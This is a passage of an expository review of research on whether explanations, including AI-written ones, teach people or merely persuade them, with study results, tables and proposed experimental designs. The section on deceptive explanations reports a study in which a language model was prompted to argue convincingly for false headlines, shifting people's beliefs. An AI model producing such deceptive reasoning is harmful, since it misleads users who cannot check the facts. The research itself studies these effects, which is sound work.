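Technical language can make an empty reason more convincing. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One circular explanation of why some sweets give off light when crushed only restated the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Another version added that charged leptons collide and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves.

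People found circular explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon, by about 0.4 standard deviations when it was added to the plain words and about 0.2 when it replaced them. For complete explanations, which described each step between cause and effect, adding jargon made no detectable difference, and replacing plain words with jargon made the explanations less satisfying.

Cruz and Lombrozo think readers assume that jargon fills a gap in the explanation. People could tell that something was missing from a circular explanation without jargon, but they reported fewer gaps when jargon was added. This happened even with made-up words, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so people can't have been learning from what the words meant.

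Another possible explanation is that jargon makes the writer seem like an expert. Jargon did make writers seem more expert, in both circular and complete explanations, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones, so perceived expertise can't fully account for the result.

Jargon also made people more confident that they could explain the subject themselves, but their confidence fell once they tried. The researchers analysed written explanations from 374 people, and only about 22% of those written after reading jargon contained any jargon. These experiments measured how people judged explanations, not how they performed on new problems. They still suggest that readers can quickly check their understanding by trying to explain the point in their own words, which may show them that they had accepted a term in place of a reason.

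Length can mislead readers in a similar way, as it did the students in Gerjets's probability study.

### Do reasons help the truth more than error?

If people accepted any reason at all, explanations would spread false beliefs as effectively as true ones. The fairest test of this uses sincere explanations of both right and wrong answers. In *Explanations*, Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024) ran such a test with 15 financial questions, including ones on compound interest and how interest rates affect bond prices.

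One group of people answered the questions and recorded a spoken explanation of each answer, producing more than 6,900 recordings. These speakers were more likely to earn a bonus if their listener then answered correctly, so they had no reason to mislead anyone. Listeners first answered the same questions themselves. They then learned a speaker's answer to each question and, for a random selection of questions, also heard the speaker's explanation. They could then change their own answer.

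The important cases are those where the speaker and listener disagreed and one of them was right. This table shows how often listeners switched to the speaker's answer.

| Listener's first answer | Speaker's answer | Switched after learning only the answer | Switched after also hearing the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 42.8% | 55.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 23.1% | 22.9% |

Explanations helped listeners correct their mistakes without making them more likely to give up a right answer. Across all cases, accuracy rose from 55.2% to 62.7% when they heard explanations, and from 55.4% to 59.5% when they learned only the answers.

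The speakers' confidence doesn't seem to explain this. In another experiment, showing listeners how confident the speaker was, instead of playing them an explanation, did not significantly change how often they switched. The words mattered more than the voice, since people who read a transcript also became more likely to switch to right answers, by 8.1 percentage points, and no more likely to switch to wrong ones.

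Graeber and colleagues estimate that differences in the quality of arguments account for at most a quarter of the advantage of right answers, although those differences were large. Of the explanations heard by people who could correct a mistake, 55.8% contained a sound argument, compared with 4.7% of those heard by people who were already right. About 60% of the advantage is associated with what they call richness, meaning that an explanation is detailed, comprehensive and well organised. A language model scored the explanations for richness, and those for right answers scored 0.76 standard deviations higher.

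Listeners may therefore have relied partly on detail as a sign of truth. This works if people who know the answer have more to say about it than people who don't. Graeber and colleagues caution that the link between detail and truth may weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and point out that conspiracy theories can be very detailed. The link may also fail for language models, which can write a detailed, well-organised case for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one.

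Some explanations for wrong answers were also more persuasive than the average result suggests. One question asked whether actively managed funds, whose managers choose investments, systematically earn more after fees than passive funds, which usually track a market index. They do not, but 57.2% of explanations for the wrong answer said that active funds can adapt quickly to market changes. Among listeners who had been right, this argument raised the switching rate by more than 20 percentage points compared with learning only the speaker's answer.

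Listeners answered the same question twice. Someone who switched to the right answer may have understood the reason well enough to use it on another question, or may only have decided that the speaker sounded knowledgeable.

### Deceptive explanations from a language model

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an AI argues for a false conclusion. In the experiment, 589 people rated how true news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false. Others also saw a reason, which the researchers generated by having GPT-3, an early large language model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...". Everyone received both honest and deceptive feedback.

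Deceptive AI verdicts on headlines misled people even when the AI gave no reason, and adding a reason misled them further. The added reason raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 points. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were not significantly better protected.

Deceptive explanations had less influence if they were logically invalid, meaning that the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. A reader can notice that flaw without knowing anything about the subject. But a valid argument can still start from a false claim, and a reader has to know or look up the facts to catch it.

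Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not preregistered this comparison, and the deceptive texts weren't necessarily better written or more convincing. If people already leaned towards the truth, honest explanations had less room to change their ratings.

These results look inconsistent with those of Graeber and colleagues, whose listeners were no more likely to adopt a wrong answer after hearing a reason for it. One difference is who produced the reasons. In their study, people who had made a financial mistake tended to defend it with thin arguments. Danry and colleagues had a model argue for either side, selected the explanations, and checked that the honest and deceptive ones were similar in length and reading level, which removed some of the clues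 readers normally use to spot a wrong answer. The subject matters too, since a listener can work through an argument about compound interest but can't tell by reasoning alone whether a reported event happened.

### Making an explanation more persuasive

An AI can persuade people without deceiving them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested explanations that argued for the AI's actual predictions. They divided 320 people into eight groups of 40. Four groups used census data to judge whether a person earned more than a certain income, and four used facts about a student's life to judge whether the student would pass a course. For each task, one group saw GPT-4o's prediction without an explanation. The other three also saw explanations, written in a neutral style for one group, a persuasive style for another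 and an extremely persuasive style for the third.

Each participant made 20 decisions with this help and learned after each one whether it was correct. The model's predictions were correct about 67% to 69% of the time for the students and 72% to 76% for incomes. The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people rely on the AI more and decide less accurately.

The type of help made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but it affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03). People who read neutral explanations followed it significantly more often than people who saw only predictions (p = 0.03). The difference between the persuasive style and predictions alone was not significant (p just under 0.09), nor was any other difference between conditions. Having an explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than making it persuasive. The extremely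 persuasive texts contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off.

People can follow an AI more often without becoming more accurate, because they may also follow more of its mistakes. Following an AI when it is wrong is called overreliance. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw the predictions without explanations were better at telling which ones to reject.

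The effect on accuracy would be small even if reliance rose equally for right and wrong advice. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and an explanation makes people follow it in 5 more cases out of every 100, whether it is right or wrong. With only two possible answers, accuracy changes by

0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points.

An experiment of this size could easily miss a slight gain in accuracy. Explanations may therefore make people slightly more accurate by persuading them to follow an AI that is usually right, without making them better at spotting its mistakes. Signal detection analysis can separate people's general readiness to agree with the AI from their ability to tell right advice from wrong.

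The explanations were similar in length across the three styles, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether longer texts are more persuasive. It also measured only assisted performance, so it can't show whether anyone learned to predict incomes or exam results.

### Ratings that don't forecast performance

Researchers often judge explanations by asking people which ones they trust or prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such ratings with people's decisions. Participants judged from photos of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time recommended an answer.

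The AI explained its recommendations to 65 people in two ways. In one half of the experiment, it listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the other half, it showed four photos of meals it had classed as similar. Each person saw both kinds of explanation.

| Measure | List of ingredients | Similar meals |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
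| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. But they were much better at catching its mistakes when it showed photos of similar meals, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two versions. The photos could make a mistake easy to see. In one case, the AI confused churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, and showed photos of the wrong food.

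Preferences also depended on the task. Another 183 people predicted the AI's answer from its explanation instead of judging the meal themselves. Most of them preferred and trusted the version with similar meals, although they predicted equally well with either version. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forced people to study the explanations, and that similar meals took less effort to interpret. People making their own decisions could ignore the explanations or only glance at them. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

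Researchers still use ratings as a main outcome. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, November 2026) reports an experiment in which 128 people saw seven charts of how AI models reach their predictions, such as a heatmap of a circuit board with a suspected defect. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the explanations, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01.

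The text may have taught people to read the charts. It defined each type of chart and its colours, then applied these definitions to the example. People with the least experience of such charts gained the most. But the experiment didn't test understanding, so it can't distinguish learning from the feeling of understanding that a fluent text can produce.

The higher trust is also hard to interpret. The explanation of the circuit-board heatmap included a result from an earlier study, in which such heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Those figures could increase a reader's trust in the prediction even if the reader didn't understand the heatmap. Truss and colleagues found that people whose understanding ratings rose also tended to report more trust, but liking the text could raise both ratings. To show that people understood the charts, the researchers would have had to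 give them a new one without an explanation and ask what it meant.

### In defence of persuasion

An explanation can still convince people legitimately. Someone who changes their mind about a fund because they understand how fees reduce returns has reasoned well. This isn't persuasion in the narrow sense, because the change depends on understanding the reason. That person should also be able to compare two new funds with different fees.

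Accepting a conclusion without understanding it can be reasonable, since nobody has time to learn the biology behind every medicine they take. Cruz and Lombrozo point out that readers may treat unfamiliar jargon as a placeholder for knowledge that experts have, and that jargon made people more willing to defer to experts. Deferring is sensible if real experts vouch for the text and readers remember that it is the experts who understand it. It is riskier with a language model, which can use expert vocabulary whether or not its answer is right.

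Another defence is that people who aren't convinced may not study at all. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *College students think they learn less with an effective teaching method* notes that students who feel they are learning little may lose motivation and put in less effort early in a course. The problem may be common. In *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. Deslauriers and McCarty, in *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, therefore advise teachers to tell students that struggling is a sign of deep learning. Students who believe this may keep working long enough to find that it's true.

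An AI explanation could begin by convincing readers that a method is worth learning. If this makes them study harder, they should do better on new problems, and a transfer test can measure that improvement. The test has to let people decide how long to study, though, because a fixed limit of, say, fifteen minutes would hide much of the benefit.

A text that persuades readers a method is useful gives them a reason to keep studying it, but they have a reason to stop if it also persuades them that they already understand the method. Cruz and Lombrozo raise the concern that language models' use of jargon may lead people to stop looking for information too soon.

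## Experimental designs that separate understanding from persuasion

Researchers usually measure persuasion by what people believe and learning by what they can do. A rise in belief doesn't show whether readers followed the reasons or just trusted the text. To find out, researchers can give people either a sound or an unsound explanation of the same answer, then measure how strongly they believe the answer and how well they solve new problems without help.

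### Two kinds of explanation, two outcomes

Suppose the AI again recommends that a technician first check a 16-joint cable between joints 8 and 9. One group sees only this recommendation. A second group also reads a sound reason for it, which is that either result will rule out half the joints. A third group reads an invented reason for the same correct advice, which is that checks are most reliable in the middle of a cable because the power is steadiest there.

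Every participant rates how likely the recommendation is to be right, then solves new problems alone. In one problem, an earlier check on a 24-joint cable found power between joints 8 and 9. Participants who apply the sound reason would next check between joints 16 and 17, the middle of the joints that could still be faulty, while those who apply the unsound reason would check between joints 12 and 13, the middle of the whole cable.

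This table shows what different hypotheses predict, compared with the group that saw only the recommendation.

| Hypothesis | Belief after sound text | Belief after unsound text | New problems after sound text | New problems after unsound text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations only persuade | Rises | Rises | No change | No change |
| Explanations teach, and readers reject bad reasons | Rises | No change | Rises | No change |
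| Sound explanations teach, and both kinds persuade | Rises | Rises | Rises | No change |
| Readers learn whatever rule the text contains | Rises | Rises | Rises | Falls |

Three of the four hypotheses predict the same beliefs, so only results on the new problems can distinguish them. The experiment also needs the group that gets no explanation. Without that group, if readers of the sound text do better than readers of the unsound text, researchers can't tell whether the sound text helped or the unsound text did harm.

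### A trial with architectural styles

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. The researchers asked 160 people to classify photos of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve with their group's assigned help, then six more alone. The AI's answers were always right, but one group saw explanations that cited features of the other styles. Afterwards, people described each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

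| Help with the twelve buildings | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 57% |
| AI's answer | 88% | 65% | 62% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 93% | 73% | 60% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86% | 63% | 55% |

Because the AI was always right, people's accuracy with its help also shows how often they followed its answers. Incorrect explanations did not make people more likely to follow the AI than its answer alone did, so the trial couldn't show much about what happens when an unsound explanation convinces people.

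Spitzer and colleagues predicted that incorrect explanations would lower accuracy on the final buildings, but the difference from correct explanations was not significant (p = 0.085). The advantage of correct explanations over answers alone is also doubtful, because the group with correct explanations started about 7 percentage points ahead and both groups improved by about 14 points from the pretest. People who saw incorrect explanations improved by 11 points, probably because the twelve correctly labelled buildings taught them something regardless of the explanations.

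People wrote worse descriptions after incorrect explanations than after answers alone (p = 0.046), which was the clearest sign of harm. They may have learned false reasons that a test of six photos was too short to detect.

### Controls for the crossed design

Another group could read a persuasive text that leaves out the method, such as a claim that the best engineers always start between joints 8 and 9 and that this saves hours of work. Unlike the unsound explanation, this text gives readers no rule to apply to another cable. If they believe the recommendation as strongly as readers of the sound explanation but do worse on new problems, the difference can't be due to how convinced they were.

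The texts should be equally long and equally easy to read. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier account of the experiment on false headlines. It describes texts matched for length and readability, with no significant differences in sentiment or subjectivity. The experiment had 1,192 participants, about half of whom judged trivia instead of headlines, but it measured only belief. A pilot should also check that the unsound text convinces people, because otherwise the trial compares a good explanation with an obviously bad one.

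Some test problems should make the explained conclusion misleading, such as the cable on which joint 1 causes nine faults out of ten. Researchers can then count how many people still choose the middle joint. This count is more informative than the total number of wrong answers because it helps distinguish people who have adopted the conclusion, and so keep making the same mistake, from people who are guessing, whose mistakes will vary.

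The answer key must not come from the AI that wrote the explanations. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of a language model's feedback on statistics exams, found eight cases in which the feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't. A student who learned this would treat small, medium and large shirt sizes as unordered. If the same model wrote the key, the key might mark that mistake as correct, and the harmful explanation would be scored as a success. Danry and colleagues had each author independently check whether the explanations were true, following a professional fact-checker's instructions.

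Participants who read false explanations also need a debriefing. Danry and colleagues told theirs that "some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive". After a lesson, a better debriefing would name the false rule, explain why it fails and let participants try another problem. Even this may not be enough. Spitzer and colleagues cite evidence that misinformation can keep affecting people's thinking after a correction. If the test comes a week after the lesson, participants also go uncorrected for that week. Researchers can limit the harm by teaching about something invented, as Vicente and Matute did with a fictitious disease.

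### The false-trust study

Another way to separate understanding from persuasion is to have an AI explain both right and wrong answers and see whether people can tell which are which. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) did this with mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. They recruited people who had finished high school and so knew the basics, but would struggle to solve problems this hard.

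Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the other four were drawn at random from a larger set.

The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. A second group also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model produces while working towards an answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The remaining two groups read explanations that another model wrote afterwards. One group's explanations argued that the answer was right, while the other's gave arguments for and against it.

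Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged right ÷ all answers judged right.

The table also gives precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) and recall (the share of right answers that people accepted). Precision and false trust should add up to 100%, but the paper's totals are slightly off for some groups.

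| What people saw | Answers judged right | False trust | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.3% | 47.3% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 58.5% | 43.6% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 56.2% | 75.0% |
| Arguments on both sides | 57.3% | 40.9% | 59.1% | 67.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 57.9% | 76.0% |

Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of 50%, so every group did only a little better than chance. False trust was highest among people who saw only the answer, without an explanation. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues acknowledge the high false trust in the answer-only group and attribute it to people's limited knowledge of the subjects.

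### Telling right from wrong, and readiness to accept

False trust mixes two things: how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones, and how readily they accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, measures them separately. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice with the formulas

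d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the hit rate, the share of right answers people accept, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong answers they accept. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

The first measure, d′ ("d-prime"), is 0 if people accept right and wrong answers equally often, and rises as they get better at telling the two apart. The criterion, c, is 0 if they favor neither accepting nor rejecting, negative if they tend to accept and positive if they tend to reject. The formulas apply only if people's impressions vary as much for right answers as for wrong ones.

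Palod and colleagues don't report d′ or c, but their precision and recall are enough to calculate both. Recall is the hit rate. Because half the answers were wrong, the false-alarm rate is

F = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

For the answer-only group, F is 0.609 × 0.467 ÷ 0.533, or 0.534. The z values for 0.609 and 0.534 are 0.277 and 0.084, so d′ is 0.19 and c is −0.18. The same calculation for all five groups gives the results below, which do not appear in the paper.

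| What people saw | d′ (telling right from wrong) | c (negative means readier to accept) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning summary | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| One-sided explanation | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments on both sides | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.57 | −0.42 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". The criterion supports "persuasive", since people who saw either were more willing to accept answers. But d′ doesn't support "not informative", because people who saw traces were the best at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper, people accepted 75% of right answers with a trace and 60% without one, but about 54% of wrong answers either way.

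Arguments on both sides raised d′ almost as much as traces did, without making people more willing to accept answers. This is preferable when accepting a wrong answer would be harmful.

All these differences are uncertain because the groups were small. Each value of d′ comes from about 200 judgements. The gap of 0.38 between the trace and the answer alone has a margin of error of about 0.5, even if all the judgements are treated as independent. Judgements by the same person are probably correlated, which would widen the margin. The study therefore doesn't establish whether traces are informative.

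Other studies suggest that the effect depends on the task. Berger and colleagues analysed 16 experimental conditions with explanations and found no consistent change in d′ or c. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two kinds of puzzle. On visual puzzles, seeing an explanation after the AI's answer raised people's confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but left their accuracy at about 49%.

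On logic questions from the US law school admission test, ChatGPT-5's explanations helped people both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. People who saw the explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers, compared with 63% for people who saw only its answers. When the AI was wrong, they found the right answer 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the answer-only group. A reader can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, which may be harder with a description of visual patterns. Each group had only 20 people.

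### Judging an answer is not transfer

Even a high d′ wouldn't show that people had learned to solve the problems. In the false-trust study, the answer and any explanation stayed in view, so the task measured assisted performance. A reader who can't solve a physics problem can still reject an answer because its units are wrong or its reasoning trace keeps changing direction.

In the same study, when people said they didn't know how to solve a problem, those who saw traces judged 59% of the answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who saw only the answer. The traces may have helped people evaluate solutions they couldn't have produced.

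A transfer test would be easy to add. After the eight judgements, participants could try a new problem without AI, one that needs the same physics as a problem they had just seen. The exam problems may be too hard for this, so the researchers would probably have to choose easier ones.

### How persuasion can still affect a transfer test

Persuasion can affect a transfer test even though believing an answer doesn't solve the next problem, because a convincing false rule can transfer just as a true one can. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* warns that convincingly worded wrong explanations can introduce incorrect concepts without students noticing. Someone who believes such an explanation will apply it to new problems, as people did after working with the biased AI in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

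A test can miss this. If nobody had checked any of the test cables yet, and all the joints in each cable were equally likely to have failed, people who believed the story about steady power would get full marks.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar mismatch when people predict an AI's choices. Their 200 participants saw charts with highlighted sections and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Each group saw highlights that overlapped with the part the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were less accurate at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The highlights stayed in view, so this was assisted performance, but an unaided test could have the same problem. Researchers can reduce it by including test cases where the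 likely false rules give wrong answers and by asking people to explain their answers.

Confidence can also raise scores by making readers try harder. A reader who feels they have understood may spend three minutes on a hard problem that someone else would give up on after one. The group that reads a persuasive text without the method helps to detect this effect, because its members should try harder too. Researchers can also add problems that the explanation can't help with, such as anagrams after a lesson on cables. If readers of the explanation also do better on the anagrams, some of their advantage probably comes from effort. Confidence can also reduce effort, since overconfident readers may answer quickly and skip checking.

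An explainer can also teach to the test. If every question predictably mentions an earlier check, it can tell readers to "count from the last check and halve what's left" without explaining why the rule works. Readers will do well on those questions but fail when the setting changes. The risk is greater if developers train an AI to raise readers' scores.

Gains can also be narrow when nobody is trying to teach to the test. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports a trial of an AI tutor that asked students guiding questions about their mistakes. On new questions that matched what they had practised, these students scored 9 percentage points higher than students who only received explanations (p = 0.048), but the advantage did not extend beyond the practised objectives. The tutor may have taught those objectives well, so the result isn't evidence of cheating. But a test of only the matching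 questions would have made the benefit look more general than it was. To prevent this, someone who hasn't seen the explanations should write some of the test problems, and the explainer should never have access to those problems.

### Reproducing a view without adopting it

In some explanations, the AI defends a view on a question with no agreed answer, such as whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre. Measuring how many readers change their minds would reward persuasion, but an ordinary transfer test needs an answer key, which these questions don't have.

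One proposed test, called an intellectual Turing test, checks whether readers can reproduce the reasoning behind a view, whether or not they accept it. The name comes from Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a machine can pass as a person. In one form, people answer questions as a supporter of the view would, and judges try to tell their answers from those of real supporters. A multiple-choice version would be easier to mark. For example, readers could choose the reply that a supporter of a congestion charge would give to the objection that traffic will move to other streets. Real supporters would provide the answer key, and the explanation should not mention the objection.

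An opponent of the charge who understands the case for it can get full marks, while a reader who now supports it but remembers only a slogan should do badly. People could still answer multiple-choice questions correctly by recognising familiar phrases, so the wrong options should include supporters' slogans that don't answer the objection.

A high score shows that readers can reason from the view, but the view may still be wrong. An explanation could score well while leaving out everything the view's opponents know. Researchers can test for this omission by asking the same readers to answer as an opponent would. If an explanation improves readers' answers as a supporter but worsens them as an opponent, it has taught one side at the expense of the other.

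The test also suits long explanations better than short ones, because a single paragraph gives readers little chance to learn how supporters reason. For a brief introduction, researchers could instead count how many readers choose to read a fuller account, then test those readers on it.

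## Machine substitutes for human learners

All of these tests need human participants, so a developer with thousands of draft explanations can't run a trial for each one. Researchers have tried three kinds of machine substitute. A student model is a machine learner that they train with and without explanations to see whether the explanations improve it. A simulated learner is a language model that they instruct or train to act like a student with limited knowledge. An LLM judge rates the explanation itself. All three can score thousands of explanations cheaply, but the scores are useful only if the explanations that score higher also help people learn more.

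### Training a student model with and without explanations

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had a student model learn to imitate a teacher, which can be a person or another model. The teacher labels a set of examples. One copy of the student trains on the examples and labels alone, while another also gets an explanation of each label. Both copies then predict the teacher's labels for new examples, without explanations. The student's accuracy is

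A(S, T) = E[1{S(x) = T(x)}].

S(x) and T(x) are the labels that the student and the teacher give to a new example x. The term in curly brackets counts as 1 if the labels match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over new examples. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two copies:

A(S trained with explanations, T) − A(S trained without explanations, T).

This has the same form as the transfer score, but the teacher's label counts as correct even if it is wrong, as in a simulatability test.

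In one experiment, the teachers were people who had labelled film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the passages that supported each label. The student was BERT, a small language model that gives each word a weight, called attention, as it processes a text. The researchers trained one copy of BERT to put more attention on the highlighted words. With 600 training reviews, the highlights raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews, they raised it only from 81.1% to 84.0%, since a student with more examples relies less on explanations.

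The result also depends on how the student uses the explanations. When the researchers instead trained BERT to predict the highlights along with the labels, 600 reviews brought no improvement.

Removing the explanations before the test keeps them from revealing the answers, as in simulatability tests with people. Pruthi and colleagues checked this by highlighting the first tenth of every positive review and the second tenth of every negative one, which would reveal every label if the highlights stayed in view. With a model as the teacher and 1,000 training reviews, the student scored 82.8%, compared with 91.5% for a student without explanations.

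An explanation could consist of all the teacher model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs. A student model with the same structure could copy them and imitate the teacher perfectly, but a person could learn nothing from them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore allowed only explanations that people can follow, such as highlighted words, and included students whose structure differed from the teacher's.

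They used this method to rank seven ways of highlighting the words that mattered to a model. Different students and training methods produced moderately similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.52, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Highlights based on the teacher's attention ranked highest overall, and LIME's were among the least helpful.

The researchers then tried a similar test on 30 online workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with the model's outputs and highlights, then predicted its outputs for 20 reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 69% for workers who had seen attention highlights, 68% for those who had seen LIME highlights, and 75% for those who had seen random highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant. The test gives no evidence that the machine ranking is right for people, though the groups were far too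 small to show that it is wrong.

### Simulating a particular use

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a more modest role for machine learners, choosing which explanations are worth testing on people. They train a model, which they call an agent, on the same information participants would see and test it on the same questions. The agent still has the explanation during the test, so its score measures assisted performance.

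The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was to predict what a model would output. The second was to predict whether the output would rise if one feature of the input increased. The third was to determine whether someone had filled gaps in the model's training data with average values, which can distort what the model learns.

Besides LIME and Anchor, they tested SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input's features, and GAM, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. The table shows the agents' accuracy with the most data they received.

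| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Predict whether the output rises | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Detect the filled gaps | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None (model's outputs only) | 67% | 41% |

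When one explanation was much better than another for the agent, it was also better for people. But Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn that small differences between agents may not carry over to people. When predicting whether the output would rise, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, though neither difference was reliable.

The agents were also much more accurate than people. An agent's high score shows that the explanation contains the information needed for the task, but people may not find that information or know how to use it. On the same question, some people learned to use LIME well and others never did.

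The evidence for learning is even weaker. The human results for predicting the output come from Hase and Bansal's experiment, in which people could not see explanations while making their predictions. The agent had the explanations, so the human and agent results measure different things. These simulations are best for ruling out explanations that lack the necessary information, but they can't show which of the others people will learn from.

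### Why a language model is a poor novice

Student models can train on highlighted words, but a written lesson needs a learner that can read, such as a language model. A language model has probably already learned the subject, though. If it can already find a faulty cable joint, for example, a lesson on finding one will not improve its results.

Researchers often try to make a model stand in for a human learner by telling it to act like a beginner. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, call the problem with this approach the competence paradox. The model can't forget what it has learned, so its expert knowledge still shapes its answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes earlier work in which such instructions lowered models' scores but did not reliably reproduce learners' typical errors. For example, a technician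 who remembers only "check the middle" will keep making the same mistake, while a model pretending to be that technician might make a different one each time.

Prior knowledge also interferes when researchers use language models to test explanations of another AI. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) had language models predict the outputs of classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so a language model that always gave the true answer would have matched its output 50% of the time.

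Without explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets. They must have made at least 40% of the same mistakes as the classifier, probably because both found the same cases confusing. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little. In one test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the dentist class with words such as "teeth", while another listed words such as "Professor" as evidence against it. The two methods led to identical average scores.

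Replacing class names with labels such as "Class 1" is one way to stop a model from relying on what it knows, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which label stands for which class. Poché and colleagues wrote a sham explanation that revealed only which label stood for which occupation, and it beat every real method they compared it with. They recommend including a sham like this in every such test, and using tasks that the language model can't easily solve from its own knowledge. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may make better use of explanations, though they will also know more beforehand.

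### Limiting what a simulated learner knows

Yuan and colleagues argue that designers should state what a simulated learner knows, why it makes mistakes and how teaching changes it. They propose five levels for describing how fully a design does this.

| Level | What the designers specify |
|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing |
| E1 | Fixed knowledge, skills or errors |
| E2 | Knowledge that changes with an outside signal, such as progress through a course |
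| E3 | Stable misconceptions or incomplete methods that cause the errors |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning based on records of real learners |

They also distinguish simulating performance (the answers a student would give today) from simulating learning (how those answers would change after a lesson). Grading explanations requires simulating learning, because a simulator could reproduce every mistake a class makes on a test and still respond to teaching unlike anyone in the class.

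Researchers can also try to remove some of a model's knowledge instead of asking it to pretend. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) trained the language model Mistral-7B towards plausible wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on selected topics in Python programming. Its accuracy on other questions about these topics fell from about 85% to 75% when they used a tenth of the questions for this training, and to below 50% when they used four tenths or more.

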